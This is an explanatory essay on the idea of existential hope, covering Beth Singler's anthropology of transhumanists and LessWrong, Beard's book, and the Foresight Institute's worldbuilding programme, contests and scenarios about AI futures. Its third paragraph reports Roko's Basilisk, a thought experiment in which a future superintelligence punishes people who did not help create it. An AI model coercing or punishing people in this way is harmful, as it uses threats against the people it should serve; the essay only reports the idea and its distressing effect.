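In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied hope and fear by observing two groups that talk about a future transformed by technology. The first was the audience of up to about 60 people at a two-day conference in Britain in 2016, organised by a student-founded philosophical society. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and suffering. The second was the forum LessWrong, where Singler mostly read without taking part.

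At the conference, a speaker whom Singler calls E argued for "phasing out suffering", partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Members of the audience raised Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that happier people would be more active citizens and would want to explore. Singler found a belief at the conference that technology can make people happier and more rational, and that this would be progress even if it changed what it is to be human. She uses this belief as her example of existential hope.

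Singler's main example of existential despair is "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment that a member of the forum LessWrong posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence built to end suffering punishes anyone who knew it was possible and did not help to create it, a threat that is supposed to give people a reason to help now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, shut down the discussion and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Singler explains such fear through "mind out of place", her term for the anxiety people feel when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. She adapts the term from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who traced taboos to "matter out of place".

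Singler also finds anxiety behind the hope. The speakers at the conference contrasted their happy future with present suffering, and E told an audience of mostly young academics that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". She also sees the pattern of a religious apocalypse, in which the faithful receive perfect new bodies in a perfect new world. When she suggested to one group that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

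Singler's article does not draw on the 2015 report, although Cotton-Barratt had announced it on LessWrong, the forum Singler uses to illustrate despair. She contrasts existential hope with despair rather than risk, and by "existential" she mainly means concerned with humanity's existence. The Basilisk is a single episode, and several of the other frightened remarks she cites come from Twitter, where people were reacting to a video of a jumping robot. Her examples are good evidence that talk about AI can cause despair, but weak evidence about the forum's mood. She also describes her conference speakers as having positive expectations, which by Sandberg's distinction is closer to optimism than to hope.

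### Beard's *Existential Hope*

Beard (2025) also starts from anxiety, in *Existential Hope: Facing Our Future When the Signs Look Bad*. Beard, who has worked for about a decade at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, considers the threats to human survival alongside a widespread loss of meaning and purpose. Beard argues that people can answer both by giving up the sense that each of them is powerless and alone. In a talk announced by the centre, Beard described existential hope as the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able to foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. As in 2015, the term refers to a possibility, but here it is the possibility of staying safe. In the same talk, Beard recommended existential hope as a way to shift focus away from the "anxieties of existential risk".

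In *Book review*, for the *Church Times*, Stephen Cherry (2025) stresses that Beard's hope is "the fruit of other virtues" rather than cheerfulness. Those virtues are the courage to face humanity's problems, the curiosity to understand them, and enough compassion to want to solve them with others. This is more demanding than Waterworth's four conditions. A man who hid his seeds and refused to hear any news of the regime might meet all four but would lack the courage and curiosity Beard asks for.

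Cherry notes that Beard sees little value in heroic action or in striving for utopia. One chapter of the book is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place". In the Foresight Institute podcast episode *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard warned against steering the world towards a "happy ever after" and preferred that each generation make its own improvements, because that is less likely to go wrong. Beard's trust in the book is in cooperation among all of humanity rather than in heroes. David Gauntlett, in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books*, quotes Beard's conclusion that "the only way through is together" and sums up the argument as the observation that nearly all of the 8.2 billion people alive love their families and don't want to die.

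The observation is surely true, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. The citizens of rival nuclear powers all want their families to live, and that wish is part of why they support having the weapons.

The book ends with Archbishop Desmond Tutu explaining *ubuntu*, an African idea that stresses belonging, community and relationships. Beard concludes that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already oppressing and dehumanising its most vulnerable members, so saving humanity begins with how people treat each other. Cherry finds this prophetic, and thinks the main danger is the end of "humanity", meaning people's ability to love one another, more than the end of the species.

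### Decency and expected value

Beard once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2015 report, and so knows the expected-value tradition first-hand. According to their profile in The Conversation, they have also looked for alternatives to cost-benefit analysis in long-term decisions. In *Afterword*, Beard (2023) describes an early "first wave" of existential risk researchers, who were often committed to utilitarianism, transhumanism and Bayesian reasoning, and contrasts it with newer work that also attends to global injustice and bottom-up decision-making. This contrast only partly fits the 2015 report. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason with probabilities, but they let "value" stand for whatever people care about, which can include justice.

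Someone who follows the expected-value view picks the option they estimate would most increase the value of the future. Someone who follows Beard would instead start from their own sense of what is right, bring more people into the decisions, and repair the weaknesses that make hazards deadly. The design of critical infrastructure, for example, makes volcanoes far more dangerous than they need to be. A world with such weaknesses repaired would resemble the "robustly well-prepared" world that Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted, so the two views often lead to the same work.

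They can also conflict. Suppose the resistance could raise its chance of escape from 10% to 11% by abandoning a village to the police. If a free future is worth 100 and the villagers' suffering subtracts 0.1, abandoning the village raises expected value from 10 to 10.9. Someone who shares Beard's view could object that the movement would then be treating people as expendable, which is what it was formed to stop.

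A defender of expected value can correctly answer that the calculation ignores how the resistance would govern after winning. People who abandon villages may go on to govern badly, and if this makes the free future more than about 8% less valuable, abandoning the village lowers expected value. But nobody in the resistance could estimate that loss confidently, and people who badly want to win have a motive to underestimate it. They might do better in the long run by always refusing to betray a village, which would give even defenders of expected value a reason to follow Beard.

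Decency is less help in choosing between good causes. A compassionate person could work on detecting asteroids or preventing pandemics, but to choose well they need to know how likely each disaster is and how much their work would reduce the risk. The same podcast episode, also released as *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*, discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's good judgement may have prevented a nuclear war, which supports Beard's trust in personal conscience. But a world that depends on one officer's judgement is badly designed, and someone comparing expected values would want to fix the warning system.

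The episode also compares "protopia", a state of continual small improvements, with MacAskill's viatopia. Improving the world one generation at a time works only if later generations can correct earlier mistakes. They cannot do so under the regime in Example A, so preventing that regime could matter more than many generations of steady progress. Beard could reply that people who try to impose a final, perfect order are among those most likely to create such a regime.

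## The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme

The Foresight Institute asks people to describe a very good world in detail as a first step towards building it, whereas Beard distrusts detailed plans for a perfect one. The institute has supported early-stage science and technology, from nanotechnology to AI, since 1986. Its Existential Hope programme now includes a podcast, courses, prizes and fellowships.

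### From a website to a programme

Allison Duettmann, who became Foresight's president and chief executive, founded the website existentialhope.com, which was public by August 2018. That month, Moore (2018) described its 24 pages of reading lists and suggestions for action in an article for Clearer Thinking, a site that offers free courses on reasoning. Duettmann named the site after Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, but she wanted a change of outlook, from fatalism to "intelligent optimism". One page, titled "Existential Angst & Existential Hope", listed works by Nietzsche and Sartre, mixing up the term with existentialist philosophy as a forum reader had predicted in 2015. Another page covered threats to civilisation and the organisations working against them, so the site did not present hope as a replacement for work on risk.

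After a long dormant period, the Foresight Institute relaunched the site around the start of 2022 with a podcast, digital artworks and bounties, including the one for a better word than "eucatastrophe". The first podcast guest, Foresight co-founder Christine Peterson, suggested that people would gain existential hope if a dog returned to active life after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperatures). Foresight then offered a second bounty for a story about a day in a world where this had happened. The dog's revival would probably not be a eucatastrophe in the 2015 sense, because it would greatly raise the expected value of the long-term future only if it led to something much bigger.

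The programme's current definition is even further from the report's. The Foresight Institute's *What if the future could actually be good?* defines existential hope as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. A hope in the 2015 sense can be large or small, whereas this belief is true as long as a flourishing future is possible, even if it is very unlikely.

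The Foresight Institute held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023, with Toby Ord and Robin Hanson among the speakers. It had invited people to consider how to reach "a really good outcome for the future, rather than just survival". The organisers also wanted to clarify the term "existential hope" and ask why such ideas might have been sidelined (Duettmann and Erkers, *Existential Hope Day 2023*, 2023). Beatrice Erkers runs the programme and, as "elteerkers", wrote the 2023 case for hope with Skoglund.

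A year later, Foresight and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, held a two-day hackathon. The 61 people there, including mentors and judges, designed institutions for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They listed goals for such AI, looked for gaps in existing institutions and built nine prototypes (Erkers, 2024, *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*).

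The judges gave $10,000 to the Flourishing Foundation, a team that proposed to measure how well AI products support people's wellbeing and to certify the good ones. Two other teams received $5,000 each. The Global Deliberation Coordinator would convene representative assemblies from around the world to advise on problems such as AI and climate change. The Scenario Planning Institution would study possible effects of AI that governments and companies overlook.

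Participants had also voted on which kinds of goal mattered most. Erkers reports that half of the 142 votes went to either global governance, which included risk management, or the ethical and safe development of AI. Both categories are closely tied to risk, although the event was about hope, as one would expect if Greaves is right that hope and risk often call for the same work.

In 2025, the programme released a free online course, *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, which lists the Future of Life Institute as a partner. The lecturers include Anders Sandberg on neurotechnology, the policy researcher Helen Toner on who gets to decide AI's future, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer on storytelling. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Erkers, posting as elte, said the course probably wouldn't offer new concepts to readers who already worried about AI. She meant it to bring in newcomers,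 especially people without a technical background.

The programme followed this with a $10,000 contest for course participants, which closed on 30 June 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a $485,000 grant to expand the programme, partly by involving more people from around the world (*Foresight Institute*, 2026). The grant shows that the funder values the work, but it is not an independent assessment, because the funder had helped to run the hackathon and make the course.

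### How worldbuilding works

The programme's main method is worldbuilding, which novelists and scriptwriters use to make an invented setting detailed and consistent. Participants describe a future they would like for the real world, including its technology, institutions and daily life. They then ask what people could do now to bring it about, as the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* explains. One winning team imagined a future in which AI-powered prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, help society pool its knowledge.

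The described future has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be the most likely one. An earlier contest, the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, drew 144 teams and had particularly detailed rules. Entrants had to describe the year 2045, write about a day in the lives of two people living then, and write a timeline starting in 2022, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year.

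The timeline is the most useful part for planning, because an entrant who wrote that poverty ended in 2044 also had to say what happened in 2043. But the rules told entrants to assume that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had existed for at least five years and that no global catastrophe had occurred, and many people who work on existential risk would say that reaching that point is the hardest part.

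Backcasting means working back from a chosen future. According to the Association of Professional Futurists, one sets a goal and a deadline, describes how that future differs from the present, and asks what has to be happening just before it. Then one takes another step back and asks the same question. Someone who wants to be a rock star in ten years, for example, would ask where they need to be, and with whom, a year before their breakthrough.

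### One scenario, worked backwards

Participants in the 2023 Existential Hope Day wrote six scenarios together, which Foresight also released as a podcast, *Six Hopeful Visions of the Future* (2023). In one, safe bicycle paths run through the sky, and in another, people live in habitats across space. "Good Singularity" suits backcasting best because it includes dates. A singularity is a period of extremely rapid technological progress, usually driven by AI. In this scenario, progress runs at the best possible speed and stays in line with human values. Existential risks are very low, everyone receives a basic income, and a "true truth system" keeps public life honest.

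Duettmann and Erkers expected this world to arrive fully in 50 years, around 2073. Their signs of progress after ten years are fewer wars, "windfall trusts", higher approval ratings for Congress, a thriving economy and activist groups that launch faster.

The scenario stops there, but one can work further back from the basic income. Paying everyone an income requires a large and lasting source of money. A windfall trust could presumably provide it by holding a share of very large AI profits for the public. Companies would have to commit to such a trust, or governments require one, before the profits arrived, because afterwards the owners would have much more to lose. Backcasting therefore helps to identify one thing to do now, which is to draft the agreement and find companies willing to sign it.

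The method is less useful for the rest of the scenario. Higher approval ratings would be a sign that government had improved but would not cause the improvement. Nobody can work back from the truth system without knowing what it is. It might be a public archive, a network of fact-checkers or a law against lying, and each would need different preparations.

Whether "Good Singularity" describes a eucatastrophe depends on what counts as one event. Suppose this future is worth 100, every alternative is worth 0, and its chance in 2023 is 25%. Suppose also that four successes over the next 50 years raise the chance to 35%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Expected value quadruples, from 25 to 100, but no single success raises it by more than 43%. If a eucatastrophe must raise expected value by more than half, the threshold used earlier, none of the four successes is one, although the 50 years taken together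 would be.

The scenario reads mostly as gradual improvement, with some avoided catastrophes in the background. Its most likely eucatastrophe is the moment when people ensure that very powerful technology will serve human values, provided they could easily have failed. The writers say the technology is always aligned with those values but don't explain how anyone achieved this.

The criteria for the 2026 contest have a similar gap. In Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, the organisers say they want imagination, coherence, hopefulness and an ambition grounded enough that one "could trace a path there". These are sensible criteria for a good scenario, but estimating existential hope in the 2015 sense also requires judging how likely the future is and how much better it is than what would happen anyway.

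*AI Pathways*, a 2025 pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Erkers, comes closer. In one, people develop powerful "tool AI" that stays under human control and has little ability to act by itself. In the other, they speed up defensive technologies and spread power widely, an approach known as "d/acc". The Foresight Institute says it chose these futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in practical detail. Cotton-Barratt was among those who gave interviews or feedback on the tool AI scenario, though Foresight notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

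Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting site, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions. According to Foresight's *AI Pathways*, people can submit forecasts until 2030. This improves on the 2023 scenarios because each forecast gives a milestone a probability, and if the milestone isn't reached, everyone can see that the path needs revising. The forecasts still don't show how much reaching a milestone would add to the value of the future.

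### Whether people must imagine a future to build it

The Foresight Institute sums up its reason for this work as "we cannot create what we cannot imagine", which is false if taken literally. *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024) even contains a counterexample. Duettmann and Erkers write that life in electrified houses with clean water would have seemed a utopia to people living in caves, "if our ancestors had been able to even imagine it". Humanity built those houses anyway, because each generation had to imagine only the next few improvements. This is much like Beard's view of progress and suggests that people can often do without a 50-year vision.

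A weaker version of the claim, that imagining a future is useful because it can add an option, is more convincing. People who set up an institution need some idea of what it is for, and they can't choose an option nobody has thought of. Suppose a government believes it must either race to build AGI or give up the benefits. If the tool AI scenario is right that more limited systems could provide many of those benefits, the government has a third choice. The scenario can add this option even if only a few officials read it.

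In Authorlink's *Announcing the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, Foresight also argues that most familiar images of the future, such as *1984* and *Black Mirror*, are dystopian, and that having only these to draw on narrows people's imagination and their options. This may be true, but people can fear one future and still plan for another. Dystopias are also sometimes useful, since someone who has read *1984* may be quicker to recognise and resist the regime in Example A.

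The studies of hope that Sandberg cites measure a personal trait, so they don't show whether hopeful images change what people do. A better test would be to show some people hopeful scenarios and others dystopian ones, then compare their plans and whether they acted on them.

### What has come of it

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the programme's effects on participants, projects or policy. The Foresight Institute reported over 17,000 newsletter subscribers in 2026 and supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year as Existential Hope fellows. These figures indicate interest in the programme but do not measure whether it changed what anyone did.

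There is very little evidence about participants. One commenter on Erkers's launch announcement, *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, had just finished the first part and found it "really empowering" to craft a vision of the future. This is encouraging, but it describes a feeling at the start of a short course. One fellow, Fin Moorhouse, worked with MacAskill on *Better Futures*, which is substantial research on the subject, but he might well have done so without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show whether the fellowship made a difference, though with seven fellows a year this would take a long time.

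The clearest result is the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which the scenario planners had formed by May 2024. It planned to use wargames and role-play to study how people might respond to transformative AI. Duettmann and Erkers wrote that month that all three winning hackathon teams were turning their proposals into real institutions, but it is unclear what became of the two runners-up.

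The winner seems to have continued as the Flourishing Systems Foundation, whose executive director, Mingzhu He, was on the winning team. In *Deeply Hopeful Futures*, an invitation to a lunch at Stanford in June 2026, the foundation calls itself a "Foresight Existential Hope Innovation Institute". It is developing indicators of whether technology helps people and the planet to flourish, and announced a breakfast meeting on this subject in *Metrics with a Soul*.

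Lasting more than two years is an achievement for an idea from a two-day event. But He, who was already a co-founder of the Conscious Tech Collective when she came to the hackathon, might have started something similar without the prize. The event pages record 15 guests at the lunch and 55 at the breakfast, figures that again measure reach. An AI company changing a product because of the indicators would be a stronger result, but there is no sign of that yet.

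### Objections

The sharpest public criticism concerned money. In September 2025, *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* (elte, 2025) announced a prize for the best meme conveying a hopeful vision of the future. Erkers wanted references to good futures as memorable as *1984* or "P(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. A forum reader, Ben Stevenson, replied that $100 might be enough and that the rest could save children or animals. Another, titotal, thought that paying so much for a tweet could become a public relations disaster.

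The fullest reply came from Larks, a reader who was not an organiser, who argued that spreading ideas has sometimes brought very high returns and that creating a reference as important as *1984* would be worth a whole year of someone's time. Nick Laing doubted that any prize had more than a 5% chance of producing a meme nearly as strong as *1984* or P(doom). If he is right, each success would cost at least $200,000 in prize money on average. A reference as influential as *1984* could easily be worth that, but only if it changed what people did, and this part of Foresight's argument has the least evidence.

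Another objection is that hopeful visions rely too much on technology. *Between Utopia and Dystopia*, an article on imagining climate futures, raises this objection to the futurist Kevin Kelly's idea of "protopia". The article notes that Kelly treats technological progress as a prerequisite for a better world, and contrasts his version with one by Monika Bielskyte that gives more room to culture, ethics and marginalised people. This criticism is not aimed at Foresight, but it fits some of the 2023 scenarios, in which abundant energy or AI solves many problems.

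Foresight has not replied to that article, but its own work partly answers it. The 2023 scenario on personal flourishing warns that AI is "not a panacea", and two other scenarios name the concentration of power over AI as an obstacle. Recent podcast guests have discussed choosing politicians by lottery and rebuilding democracy in Poland and Hungary. Technology still has a privileged place in this work, as one might expect, since Foresight exists to promote it.

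In her 2023 essay with Skoglund, Erkers took seriously the worry that hope distracts from risk. The organisers' answer, given in Duettmann and Erkers's report on the Existential Hope Day, is to balance recognising risks with imagining good futures. Much of the hackathon's work does both. The Meme Prize is harder to defend on these grounds, because a picture of abundant energy and no disease doesn't show which dangers could prevent that future.
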